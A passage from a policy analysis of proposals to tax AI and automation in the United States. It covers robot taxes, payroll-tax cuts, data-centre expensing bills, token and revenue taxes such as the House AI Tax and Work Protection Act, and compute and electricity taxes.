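There is also good evidence that employers sometimes bear the tax themselves. Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden cut its employer payroll tax on young workers from about 31% to about 15%. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that young workers' take-home pay did not rise relative to that of slightly older workers who did not qualify, but their employment rate rose by two to three percentage points. Sweden's cut was about twice the size of the entire American employer tax, so the same policy would do less in the United States. But it would apply to the age group in which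 losses from AI seem to have started.

### Whether to tax machines at all

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government that can set its other taxes well should not tax the inputs businesses use, such as machines. Suppose a job costs $100 by machine and $105 by hand. A $10 tax on the machine would lead the company to do the job by hand. The same work would then cost $5 more, and the tax would raise nothing because the company wouldn't buy the machine. The government would do better to let the company automate, tax the resulting income or spending, and give some of the money to the worker.

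The argument depends on the government having set its other taxes well, and Acemoglu and colleagues think the American government hasn't. Suppose a company pays a worker $100 to do a task, $30 of which goes to tax, and a machine could do it for $99. The company saves $1 by automating. But the worker was willing to do the task for $70, so the economy has used $99 of equipment to replace $70 of effort. The economists call this "so-so automation", which displaces workers and hardly raises productivity.

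Their preferred remedy is to change the underlying tax rates to about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. In their model, this raises employment by 4% and makes separate taxes on automation unnecessary. Welfare rises by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption, partly because people give up free time to do the extra work.

If Congress can't change those rates, the model supports an automation tax of about 10%. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. Congress can do better still by lowering the tax on machines in general while taxing their use in tasks that people do almost as cheaply. Adding machinery to work that companies have already automated increases output and the demand for people to do the remaining work. Bores's limit on AI depreciation would also apply to this useful machinery, unless inspectors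 could distinguish it from other machinery.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020) disputes the comparison of tax rates in a related MIT report and expects higher taxes on machinery to reduce wage growth. The Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, points out that staff freed by supermarket self-checkouts can do other useful work. This is a fair objection if the supermarket keeps the staff or another employer hires them. The model assumes that employment is too low to begin with, which was easier to believe in the early 2010s than with unemployment at 4.0%.

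Other economists justify a robot tax by its effect on inequality. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs, and the government can't give those people a lower income-tax rate because it observes only what they earn. A robot tax helps them by keeping wages for routine work higher. In this model, the best tax is positive while workers too far into their careers to retrain are still employed, and zero once they retire. Uwe Thuemmel also found that the best robot tax for the United States was positive, but its benefits were small and almost disappeared as robots became cheaper.

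If a machine does a task for 1% less than a worker, a small tax can keep the worker in the job. If an AI model does the task for a tenth of the price, a 10% tax won't save the job, and a tax high enough to save it would eliminate most of the gain from automating. AI's capabilities have improved quickly in 2026, so more automation is likely to bring large savings like these. That would make the case for compensating workers stronger than the case for slowing automation.

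### Paying for government when wages shrink

Ramzanali reports that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. If AI took over much of the work, the government would lose revenue just as more people needed its help. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), the most developed treatment of this problem, divides the change into two stages.

In the first, AI displaces human labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood would then rely more on consumption taxes. These taxes collect money from the owners of AI as well as from workers, and they don't depend on anyone having a job. They also don't encourage companies to choose one method of production over another, provided companies can deduct what they buy for their business.

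In the second stage, AI systems operate autonomously, produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources themselves, for instance to build more computers. Human consumption is then too small a tax base, so the government has to tax the systems' own accumulation. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a forest. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future, and a patient society would take less at first.

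In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood draw a practical distinction between AI services that people consume and AI that businesses use to produce something else. A personal chatbot subscription belongs in the first group, and a server that helps to design medicines belongs in the second. For most of the transition this counts against Bores's depreciation limit, which would tax productive capital, although it fits well with his wish to tax wages less. (Korinek discloses in the Brookings edition of *Public finance in the age of AI* that he holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

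Whether the first stage has begun depends partly on how labour's share is measured. Its share of gross output was at a record low in mid-2026, but the Cato Institute (2026) finds that its share of net income, after taxes and depreciation, is within its historical range around an average of 69%. The two measures can differ because computers wear out quickly and companies use more of their output to replace them. Neither workers nor owners can spend that part, so the net figure better shows who is gaining.

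Even a large shift of income towards capital might not severely damage federal finances. In modelling discussed in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, federal debt falls most when AI costs workers their jobs and the savings go to people at the top. Taxes reach only a fraction of that income, and taxing it at ordinary income-tax rates would bring the debt below its current share of GDP. Ramzanali expects revenue to fall if income moves from wages to capital, because the law taxes capital more lightly. The modelling suggests that growth could outweigh that loss, but it supports his view that capital income needs a heavier tax.

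### Finding the investment that replaces workers

The simplest way to apply Bores's limit would be to take expensing away from a company that buys AI equipment and then employs fewer people.

Suppose a company with 1,000 staff buys $10 million of servers and cuts 50 jobs that paid $100,000 each. Losing expensing would be a one-time cost of about $230,000, or $4,600 per job cut, while the company would save more than $5 million a year in pay and payroll tax. It could also avoid the rule by cutting the jobs before buying the servers, putting the servers in a subsidiary with no employees, or renting them. A growing business could replace a whole department and still keep expensing because it was hiring elsewhere. A business that cut jobs after losing a customer would lose expensing even though its servers had nothing to do with the cuts.

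A tax on layoffs would at least reach employers that buy AI as a service. Ramzanali lists one among his automation taxes, along with a surcharge for displaced workers. The United States already has a weak version, because states generally charge employers more for unemployment insurance when more of their former staff claim benefits. But a layoff tax does nothing for graduates whom companies never hire, and it could discourage hiring because each new employee adds to the tax an employer might later owe. This is a serious drawback if AI first slows the hiring of young people.

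South Korea avoided the problem of proof by changing the tax treatment of a whole class of equipment. Companies could subtract 3% to 7% of the cost of productivity-raising equipment, including automation, from their tax bills, depending on their size. In 2017 the government announced that it would cut this credit by up to two percentage points. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, but it only reduced a subsidy, by at most $20,000 on a $1 million machine. Korean factories had 710 robots for every 10,000 workers in 2017 and 1,012 in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Those figures don't show how many robots companies would have bought with the full credit, but a price change of at most 2% was unlikely to save many jobs.

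### The data-centre bills

Two Democratic senators would also base tax treatment on the type of investment. One of them, Mark Warner of Virginia, introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* in July 2026. It would end expensing for property in any data centre that devotes at least 20% of its use to developing or operating AI, unless the centre has a gold or platinum green-building certificate. Whether the AI replaced workers would not affect a centre's eligibility for the tax break.

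Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) object in a Tax Foundation analysis, *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, that the bill does not explain how to measure the 20%. The measure could be floor space, electricity or computing time, and the percentage might change every month in a centre that rents its computers to many customers.

They also estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or between about $17 billion and $47 billion depending on how many centres it covered. Revenue would start at $6.9 billion in 2027, shrink to $0.6 billion by 2033 and turn negative in 2034. On the $1 million server, for example, the government would collect $168,000 more in the first year without expensing, then give all of it back over the next five years as the company took its remaining deductions. New collections would exceed these repayments while investment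 was growing quickly, but later fall below them. If a trigger started Bores's payments in the mid-2030s, the bill would already be losing revenue.

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would add a permanent tax on data centres. The committee's Democratic staff paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would end expensing and several other tax benefits for new data centres and tax operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit" rate. Small data centres that serve only a company's own staff would be exempt if the company doesn't sell AI or cloud services. For all but the largest operators, the tax would fall in proportion to the share of equipment from before 2024, so a centre with $1 million of old equipment and $4 million of new would pay 20% less.

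Many AI companies run their models in their own data centres, where no customer pays separately for the computing, so a company could avoid the tax by owning its supplier. To prevent this, the staff paper proposes complicated rules that would assign minimum receipts to the biggest operators and users, based on a share of the cost of buildings and equipment, running costs such as wages and electricity, and a profit margin. It suggests applying them to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets and to centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

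In October Wyden released draft legislation that would also deny research tax credits to data centres. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the new tax as a way to fund worker assistance.

Unlike a limit on depreciation, Wyden's tax would bring in money every year. It would also reach AI bought as a service, but only by raising its price. A 3% tax would add about 1.5% to the cost of a service if computing made up half of that cost. The burden on operators could be much heavier, because they couldn't deduct their expenses. Lautz and colleagues calculate that a 4% tax on receipts takes 40% of a company's net income when profit is 10% of sales, and 200% when profit is 2%. The tax would also build up along a chain of suppliers, because each sale would include the tax on the one before.

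Neither proposal deals with foreign data centres, though American customers can use AI that runs in them. The staff paper leaves this issue for further study but covers data centres in space.

### The case for expensing

Supporters of expensing see it as the correct treatment of investment, and on that view it is odd to deny it to one industry. With slower depreciation, a company pays for a server today but deducts part of the cost years later, when delay and inflation have made the deduction worth less. It can deduct wages at once, so slower depreciation favours hiring workers over buying machines. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) notes that Wyden's plan would give data-centre equipment slower write-offs than equipment with other uses. Because nearly all business equipment qualifies for expensing, the plan would penalise data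 centres, whether or not its purpose is justified.

Expensing also leaves the government a share of unusually large profits. The government pays for 21% of the server through the deduction and takes 21% of what the server earns. These amounts cancel out if the server only covers its costs, but if it earns ten times its price, the government gets 21% of the gain. Lautz and colleagues argue that taxes on profits, capital gains and property will probably capture exceptional returns from AI. The argument is less convincing for capital gains, because investors pay no tax on gains in shares they hold until death.

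The employment evidence gives Bores little support. A study by Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, compared American counties whose industries gained a lot from bonus depreciation with counties whose industries gained little. Investment was 3.3% higher and employment 2% higher in the first group. Companies that bought more equipment apparently needed more workers to use it. Wages did not change, which doesn't fit the Tax Foundation's claim that expensing raises them. But the equipment was mostly ordinary machinery, and AI that does a whole job may not create the same demand for workers.

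The Democratic staff reply that data centres no longer need encouragement. The largest cloud companies are set to spend roughly $700 billion on them this year, and many would presumably go ahead even with slower deductions. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Republicans such as Mike Rounds of South Dakota worry that taxing AI would send its development abroad. Lautz and colleagues share that concern, but their model puts the long-run cost of Warner's bill at less than 0.05% of GDP.

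The depreciation limit would do little for Bores's goals whether or not it changes how much companies build. It would save few jobs if companies would build the data centres anyway. If it made them build less, it might slow the replacement of workers, but it would also raise less money for the dividend. Most of the money it raised would be tax the government would have collected later.

### Making hiring cheaper

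Cutting the payroll tax would address the real asymmetry between workers and machines, but it would cost far more than any of these changes would raise. Each percentage point off the employer's rate would cost roughly $100 billion a year. Warner's bill would raise about $3 billion a year on average, enough to cut the tax on a $100,000 salary by about $30. When Congress cut the workers' share by two points in 2011 and 2012, it protected Social Security by replacing the lost money from general revenue. A lasting cut would need a permanent source of replacement revenue, such as a consumption tax of the kind Korinek and Lockwood describe.

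A narrower cut is more realistic. Congress could exempt the first $20,000 of each salary from the employer's tax, which would help most where pay is low. Or it could follow Sweden and reduce the rate for workers in their early twenties. The cut for young workers would cost much less and go directly to the group with the clearest signs of trouble. But employers might choose a 24-year-old over a 28-year-old to save on tax, and most of the money would go to jobs that would have existed anyway.

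A hiring credit is meant to avoid that waste by paying only for new employees. In 2009 France relieved small firms of payroll taxes on new low-paid hires, and Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon found that this raised employment without affecting wages. American states have had less consistent results. David Neumark and Diego Grijalva found that some state credits produced a lot of hiring but much less growth in employment, as workers came and went. Credits worked better when they were for hiring the unemployed, or when states could take back the money from employers that missed their targets.

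The French credit worked partly because it was temporary and firms did not expect it, so hiring credits are a poor match for a trigger that Congress publishes in advance. As the economy approached the threshold, employers would have a reason to delay hiring until the credit began, which could lower employment enough to start the payments. Congress could reduce that risk by backdating the credit to cover anyone hired in the previous six months.

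## Taxing the use of AI

A limit on depreciation hardly affects an employer that buys AI as a service. Bores's token tax would reach that employer because it applies to the use of AI rather than to equipment. To write it into law, Congress would have to decide what to count, whose use to tax and who sends in the money. The sensible answers would make it resemble an ordinary sales tax on AI more than a charge on tokens.

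### What a token measures

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Developers use different tokenizers, so one model might split a 1,000-word contract into 1,300 tokens and another into 1,600. A fixed tax per token would then cost the second model's customers 23% more for the same contract. People writing in Hindi would also pay more tax than people writing in English, because developers train tokenizers mostly on English text and the same sentence tends to become more tokens in Hindi.

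*Position*, by three Oxford researchers, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), gives the most detailed design for a token tax. They are not very concerned about differences between tokenizers, because a tax would encourage developers to use fewer tokens and so less energy. But a developer could also merge common phrases into single tokens, which would lower the count while the model did much the same work.

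Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the customer sees only a summary of it or nothing. If a model produces 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer, a tax of $0.50 per million output tokens comes to about a quarter of a cent if the reasoning counts, and about an eighteenth of that if it doesn't. The reasoning should count, since it takes most of the computation, but only the developer knows how long it was. As Irwin and colleagues point out, a dishonest company could overstate the number of reasoning tokens to its customers and understate it to the government.

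An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubted that anyone could define a single token, and warned that a tax without an identifiable base is "in trouble". This is a serious problem for a tax on the number of tokens, but much less so for a tax on what customers pay for them.

### A fixed charge or a percentage

The investor Mark Cuban has suggested charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to the newsletter ranbeer. At the token volumes the newsletter reports for late 2025, a 50-cent charge would have raised about $9 billion a year. The charge would be a larger percentage of the price for cheap models than for expensive ones.

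| Price per million tokens | A $0.50 charge, as a share of the price | A 3% tax, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5% | $0.30 |
| $1 | 50% | $0.03 |
| $0.10 | 500% | $0.003 |

As a share of the price, the fixed charge is largest on the cheapest models, which businesses tend to use for routine work such as sorting emails. That share also grows as prices fall, without any vote in Congress. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, puts the fall at roughly 200-fold a year for two years. That figure presumably describes the cost of matching an older model's performance. It can't describe the price of a typical token, because $10 would have become a fortieth of a cent. Even a single tenfold drop would raise the tax from 5% of the price to 50%.

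Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked the idea by asking people to imagine "a bit tax in 1995". The comparison is a good argument against a fixed charge. A tax of one cent per megabyte might have looked tolerable in 1995, but today it would add $50 to the cost of streaming a five-gigabyte film. The comparison is a weak argument against a tax set as a percentage of the price, because that tax would have fallen along with the cost of sending data.

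A percentage tax also avoids most of the problem of counting tokens. If reading a contract costs the same with two models, their customers owe the same tax, however many tokens each model used. The bill already includes any reasoning the customer pays for. Irwin and colleagues also choose a percentage, so with a 10% tax, tokens that cost $1 would be taxed ten cents. They still want separate rates for different model families and languages, but these seem unnecessary when the tax is based on the price.

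A percentage tax would raise little if AI became very cheap. At 3%, the tax on an AI system that replaced a $50,000 clerk for $500 a year would be $15. Bores's warrants could also raise little in that case, whereas a fixed charge would raise more. A percentage is still safer, because setting it too low only loses revenue, which Congress can correct, while an outdated fixed charge could make the cheapest uses of AI unaffordable.

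### Who sends in the money

The company that bills the customer is the obvious one to collect the tax, just as shops collect sales tax. Irwin and colleagues would also have cloud companies, which rent computers to many AI developers, check the number of tokens. A cloud company would first try to verify the number without seeing how the model works. If that failed, it would apply an average figure for that type of model. Norway similarly taxes oil at official "norm prices", so that companies can't reduce their tax by reporting low prices. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings.

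The researchers accept that the first two methods don't work yet, so for now auditors would have to start with the last resort, which exposes trade secrets. The check is also weak where one company owns both the model and the cloud, as Google does. With a percentage tax, auditors could mostly compare tax returns with sales records, and would need to count tokens only where there was no sale. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, the abstract of a seminar Irwin gave in October 2026, acknowledges that many technical, economic and legal questions remain unanswered.

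### Which uses to tax

Bores would tax commercial use of AI. Irwin and colleagues would instead tax only final consumption and exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. They follow Korinek and Lockwood, who don't want to tax what businesses use to produce other things. Under that rule, someone who pays $20 a month for help with recipes and holidays would owe tax, but a bank that spent $20 million replacing its call centre with AI would not.

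Korinek and Lockwood could reply that a broad consumption tax would collect the money later, when the bank's owners and customers spent their gains. But a tax on AI services alone would not collect it, and would miss most of the AI use that replaces workers. Bores's choice makes more sense for a programme meant to share the gains from replacing workers, even if it is less efficient.

Personal and commercial use are hard to separate. A freelance translator may use a personal subscription for work, and so may an employee whose firm hasn't bought a business one. The simplest solution is to tax business accounts and exempt personal ones. Some small firms would use personal accounts to save a few dollars, but large employers need the security and administrative controls that come with business contracts. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (May 2026), Casar instead proposed taxing both big corporations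 and individual users, with a higher rate for the corporations.

Free and bundled AI is harder to tax. A 3% tax on the price of a free chatbot raises nothing. An office suite that includes an AI assistant may cost $30 a month. The seller might attribute $2 of that to the assistant, making the tax six cents, while the government might attribute $10, making it thirty cents. Many states tax the whole price of a bundle of taxed and untaxed goods unless the seller can separate the parts. That would work here too, but people who never use the assistant would still pay the AI tax on the whole suite.

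### The House bill

The most developed token tax proposal in Congress is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California introduced on 6 August 2026. The official record (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026) lists a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage" as the bill's first purpose, but for most companies it would work as a tax on revenue.

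The tax covers companies that develop large foundation models (general-purpose models that can do many tasks), sell access to them or modify them, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation for households. An ordinary business that pays for a chatbot would not owe the tax itself. Some research and nonprofit uses are exempt.

Each year a covered company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger. The first is 2% of the market value of its tokens. The second is 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. If *V* is the value of the tokens and *R* is the revenue, including those transactions, the tax is

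max(0.02 × *V*, 0.03 × *R*).

The token calculation gives the larger amount only when *V* is more than one and a half times *R*. A company that sells $1 billion of tokens at market price would owe $20 million based on tokens and $30 million based on revenue, so it would pay 3% of its revenue. A company with the same revenue that also runs a popular free chatbot might process tokens worth $4 billion, in which case it would owe $80 million based on tokens. The token calculation is therefore a sensible backstop for AI that companies give away or bundle with something else.

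That depends on counting free tokens. PRIA describes the base as the tokens a company processes, which includes free ones. But the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens that companies "sell". If only those counted, a free chatbot would escape the tax and the token calculation would rarely matter. If free tokens do count, someone must decide what they are worth. Developers offer discounts for bulk purchases and for work that can wait overnight, so even tokens from a model with a published price have several market values.

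"The tax starts small, but if unemployment goes up, the tax rate goes up," Casar said in Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). The starting rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and both rise by formula above that. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which adds to the official count people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the official rate, so the starting rates would apply at the November 2026 official rate of 4.0%.

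The U-4 unemployment rate responds to layoffs faster than labor force participation does, though it too could miss a loss of entry-level jobs. Because the formula ignores the cause of unemployment, AI companies would pay more in any deep recession, including one caused by a banking crisis.

Casar had earlier pointed to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone service through a charge on telecoms companies. Regulators reset the charge every quarter to raise the amount the fund needs. The precedent is discouraging, since the charge rose from about 6% of interstate phone revenue in 2000 to more than 30% in recent years, largely because that revenue kept shrinking. AI revenue is more likely to grow, but if it slumped, the rising rate could push customers towards AI that the tax doesn't reach.

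The bill would start taxing transactions one year after it became law, even if unemployment was low. Bores leaves open whether to collect money before a trigger is met, but the bill's sponsors have chosen to do so. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. If mass unemployment counted as one, the tax might stop when its revenue was most needed.

The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration inside the Labor Department, not a dividend. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, nonprofits and others to hire people for work such as child care and building homes. PRIA reports that the jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health cover comparable to that of federal employees, and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training each year. The bill would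 also authorise $20 million a year, from 2027 to 2031, for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours. Casar prefers jobs to a basic income because he thinks most Americans want to work, but the same tax could fund either.

Revenue from the tax would depend on sales of AI, not on layoffs. If businesses bought a great deal of AI and used it to make their existing staff more productive, the tax would raise plenty of money with few laid-off workers to spend it on. So Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, isn't quite right when she says the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs.

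### Ways around the tax

Instead of buying AI, a company can download an open-weight model (a trained model that its developer has published for others to use) and run it on its own machines. There is then no sale to tax. Under the House bill, the company itself would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. An inspector would face the same problem of proof as with the limit on depreciation.

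Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, with built-in hardware checks that show how companies use them. Inspectors could use it to find large installations, but not small models that run on an ordinary desktop. It would also require many governments to cooperate, and inspectors would learn a lot about what companies do with their own computers.

A low rate is the cheaper way to keep companies from avoiding the tax by running their own AI systems. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI services would save $30,000 by escaping a 3% tax, which isn't enough to pay one engineer to run its own system. If the company spent that $1 million on a model priced at $1 per million tokens, Cuban's tax of 50 cents per million tokens would cost it $500,000 a year, which could easily make it worthwhile to move the work in-house.

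Critics worry most that a tax would push customers towards AI run abroad. The AI Daily Brief argues that a tax on providers would in effect subsidise foreign AI, because American businesses would switch to foreign suppliers. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, called it a tax on American companies that makes foreign models more attractive. They are right about a tax based on the seller's location. Irwin and colleagues would base the tax on the customer's location, so an American business would owe the same amount whether the model ran in Virginia, Ireland or Singapore, and American developers would not owe the tax on sales abroad.

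The European Union already collects value-added tax on digital services this way. Foreign sellers register and charge the tax to consumers, while business customers generally report it themselves. The United States has no federal sales tax, so it would have to build such a system. Some small foreign sellers would ignore the tax. A multinational could also have its Irish subsidiary buy the AI and send the results to its American office. Auditors would need time to find this, though few companies would reorganise themselves to save 3%.

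Underpriced sales between affiliated companies are an older problem. Suppose an AI developer and an advertising business have the same owner, and the developer charges the business $10 million for AI worth $100 million. A 3% tax on the stated price would raise $300,000 instead of $3 million. The House bill addresses this by counting related-party transactions and taxing tokens at their market value.

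Disputes over such prices can last for decades. In 2023 Microsoft disclosed that the tax authorities wanted another $28.9 billion, mainly over how it had divided profits among its subsidiaries between 2004 and 2013. AI should be easier to value when the developer sells the same model to the public, because a model kept for internal use may have no outside price to compare.

The opposite mistake is to tax the same AI twice. A start-up might buy $60 of AI from a developer, adapt it for dentists and sell the product for $100. If both companies pay 3%, the government collects $4.80 on a $100 product. A company that built its own model would pay only $3, so the tax would favour the biggest companies. The usual solution is to give the start-up credit for the $1.80 already paid, which removes the double tax but adds paperwork.

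### Who bears the cost

Casar wants a tax on "AI providers, not consumers". Congress can decide who sends in the money but not who bears the cost. Economists call the division of that cost tax incidence, and it depends on how easily providers and consumers can each do without the transaction.

In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax is roughly

*S* ÷ (*S* + *D*),

where *S* is the percentage by which sellers expand supply when the price rises by 1%, and *D* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, buyers bear three-quarters. A 3% tax on $10,000 of AI comes to $300, of which the buyer pays about $225 through higher prices and the seller absorbs $75.

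The split between sellers and customers would probably change over time. While data centres are full, sellers can't offer much more AI at any price and already charge what customers will pay, so most of the tax would come out of their revenue. Over several years, investors could build fewer data centres, which would raise prices. Nobody has measured these effects for AI, and Irwin and colleagues list them among the subjects that still need research. They worry that customers who can only just afford AI would have to give it up.

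The tax could hurt small firms more than large ones. The Oxford design exempts AI companies with revenue below a threshold, but most small businesses buy AI rather than sell it. A five-person law firm that spends $6,000 a year on AI from a big developer might pay another $180. A large competitor could negotiate a discount or run its own model. Congress could exempt the first $10,000 of each customer's purchases, but sellers would then have to track every customer's total, and some firms would split their accounts to stay under the limit.

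A 3% tax would add at most about 60 cents a month to a $20 consumer subscription. Bores might exempt personal use, which would remove this direct cost, but consumers would still pay indirectly because businesses would pass some of their own tax on to them. The indirect cost would be tiny at first. If AI made up 2% of a shop's costs, a 3% tax would raise its total costs by 0.06%.

The tax also leads people to give up some uses of AI that were worth more than they cost, a loss that raises no revenue. This loss grows roughly with the square of the tax rate. If buyers bear the whole tax and cut their purchases by 1% for each 1% rise in price, a 3% tax on $100 of AI spending raises about $2.91 and causes a loss of about 5 cents. A 30% tax raises $21 and causes a loss of $4.50.

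A low rate therefore does little harm to the economy, but it won't save many jobs. Casar's office says the bill would help to cancel out the tax break for automating a job. An employer pays $3,825 in payroll tax on a clerk earning $50,000. If an AI service could do the same work for $5,000 a year, a 3% tax would add at most $150. Cancelling out the payroll tax saving would require a rate of 76.5%, and even then the AI would cost less than a fifth as much as the clerk.

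### Executives and their critics

Several people who would pay a tax on AI use have spoken in favour of one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that the government take 3% of revenue from the use of AI models and redistribute it. Osmonbekov reports that he called this a "reasonable solution to the problem", though it was against his economic interest. The House bill's tax on revenue starts at the same rate. According to Roll Call, Amodei also told the world's billionaires in a January essay that if they didn't support a good version of such taxes, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

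Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". OnLabor, a blog about labour law, notes that executives at the investment firm Bridgewater make a similar case, and describes the price of a token as a wage for machine labour. That comparison is a good argument for putting some tax on AI, but it doesn't help much in setting the rate, because a machine's "wage" is so much smaller than a person's that taxing it at the payroll tax rate would take almost nothing.

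Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use. Such a tax costs a company less than it seems to if its competitors also pay it and they can all raise their prices. Being willing to pay it also isn't support for any particular law. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic told Osmonbekov whether it backed the proposals in Congress.

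Ryan Petersen, who runs the freight company Flexport, nominated the token tax for a "2026 Dumbest Economic Thinking Award". In Leddy's survey of AI tax proposals for Thomson Reuters, economists Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings warn that a tax on AI would slow adoption and might not raise enough to deal with the national debt. In their article for the Tax Policy Center, they criticize politicians for choosing a tax before deciding what it is for.

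This is a fair criticism of Casar, who wants the tax both to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs. He calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug". But the tax raises no money from the AI purchases it prevents. At 3% it would do little to slow adoption, so it makes more sense to judge the bill as a way to raise money.

The Tax Foundation opposes a special tax on AI and points out that governments usually put excise taxes on goods such as cigarettes. Every cigarette does some harm, so it makes sense to tax them all. But a tax on AI tokens would treat a token that helps a doctor check a diagnosis the same as one that replaces a receptionist. This is a strong argument against a high tax meant to discourage AI. It matters less if the purpose is to raise revenue, because ordinary sales taxes also apply to harmless things. Still, a tax on one product needs a reason for singling it out.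 The reason Bores gives is that the public helped create AI and deserves a share of the proceeds.

Bunn and Muresianu (2026), of the Tax Foundation, object that many commentators want serious changes to the tax system while AI's effect on the economy is still unknown. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg Government that he doesn't expect AI to displace workers too quickly for the country to handle. He sees no reason why taxes on income and consumption should stop working because AI generates the income. Existing taxes apply to the profits and spending that AI produces, but a tax on sales would also raise money immediately from AI companies that don't yet make a profit.

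### Taxing revenue, computing power or electricity

If the tax depends on what customers are billed anyway, Congress could tax AI companies' revenue instead of tokens. According to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, has drafted a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on that revenue. "Progressive" presumably means that companies with more revenue would pay a higher rate. "Non-deductible" means that companies couldn't subtract the tax from their taxable profits, so a $100 charge would cost a profitable company paying 21% corporate tax the full $100 instead of $79. A companion bill would start an "automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters.

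A revenue tax is simpler than a token tax but has the same weakness with free and bundled AI. It also requires companies such as Microsoft and Google to separate their AI revenue from their other revenue. The House bill combines the two taxes, which deals with this reasonably well.

A tax on computing power would be based on the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform, whether or not anyone is billed for them. It would therefore cover free chatbots, AI that companies use internally and models they run on their own machines. In May, Casar wanted to count computing power alongside tokens to stop companies from manipulating token counts. But a tax on computing power would miss AI that runs abroad, and it would apply to the training of new models, which brings in no revenue until much later. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the tax could slow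 innovation, reduce productivity gains and make American companies less competitive.

Irwin and colleagues object to a compute tax for a different reason. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, the tax falls by half, although the AI still displaces the same amount of human work. They say a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they recommend a percentage of the price, so their tax would also fall if competition forced the developer to pass on its savings. They are open to combining the two taxes, which would close some of the gaps in each, since a token tax would cover sales to customers served from abroad and a compute tax would cover AI that nobody sells.

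Some opponents want to rule out taxes aimed at AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance drafted a model law that would stop states from enacting taxes that "unfairly disadvantage" AI. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model laws for conservative state legislators, adopted it in July 2025, according to the alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025). The law would bind only the states that passed it, so it would not stop a federal token tax.

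Electricity use is the easiest thing to measure, because meters already record it. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, has proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, alongside a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations. In August, Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced a House bill that sets a rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour for data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Salinas estimates that the tax would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of what American data centres used in 2023. They use more now, so the tax would probably raise more.

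The electricity tax would barely affect the price of AI. The tax on a server that draws ten kilowatts all year would be $876, and a modern AI server of that size can cost $300,000 or more. A much higher rate would raise more money, but it would also fall on data centres that stream films or keep bank records, while AI in foreign data centres would go untaxed. An electricity tax is better suited to the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, such as new power lines, and Salinas would let the money go to housing, infrastructure and cleaning up hazardous waste.

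## Taking public stakes in AI companies

Taxes on AI use would cost somebody money every year, regardless of how AI companies performed. Bores's warrants would cost a company's owners nothing unless its shares rose above a very high strike price. He expects that to happen when AI is replacing workers, which is also when the dividend would be due. The design is clever and fairly cheap, but that expectation may well be wrong.

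### How the warrants would pay

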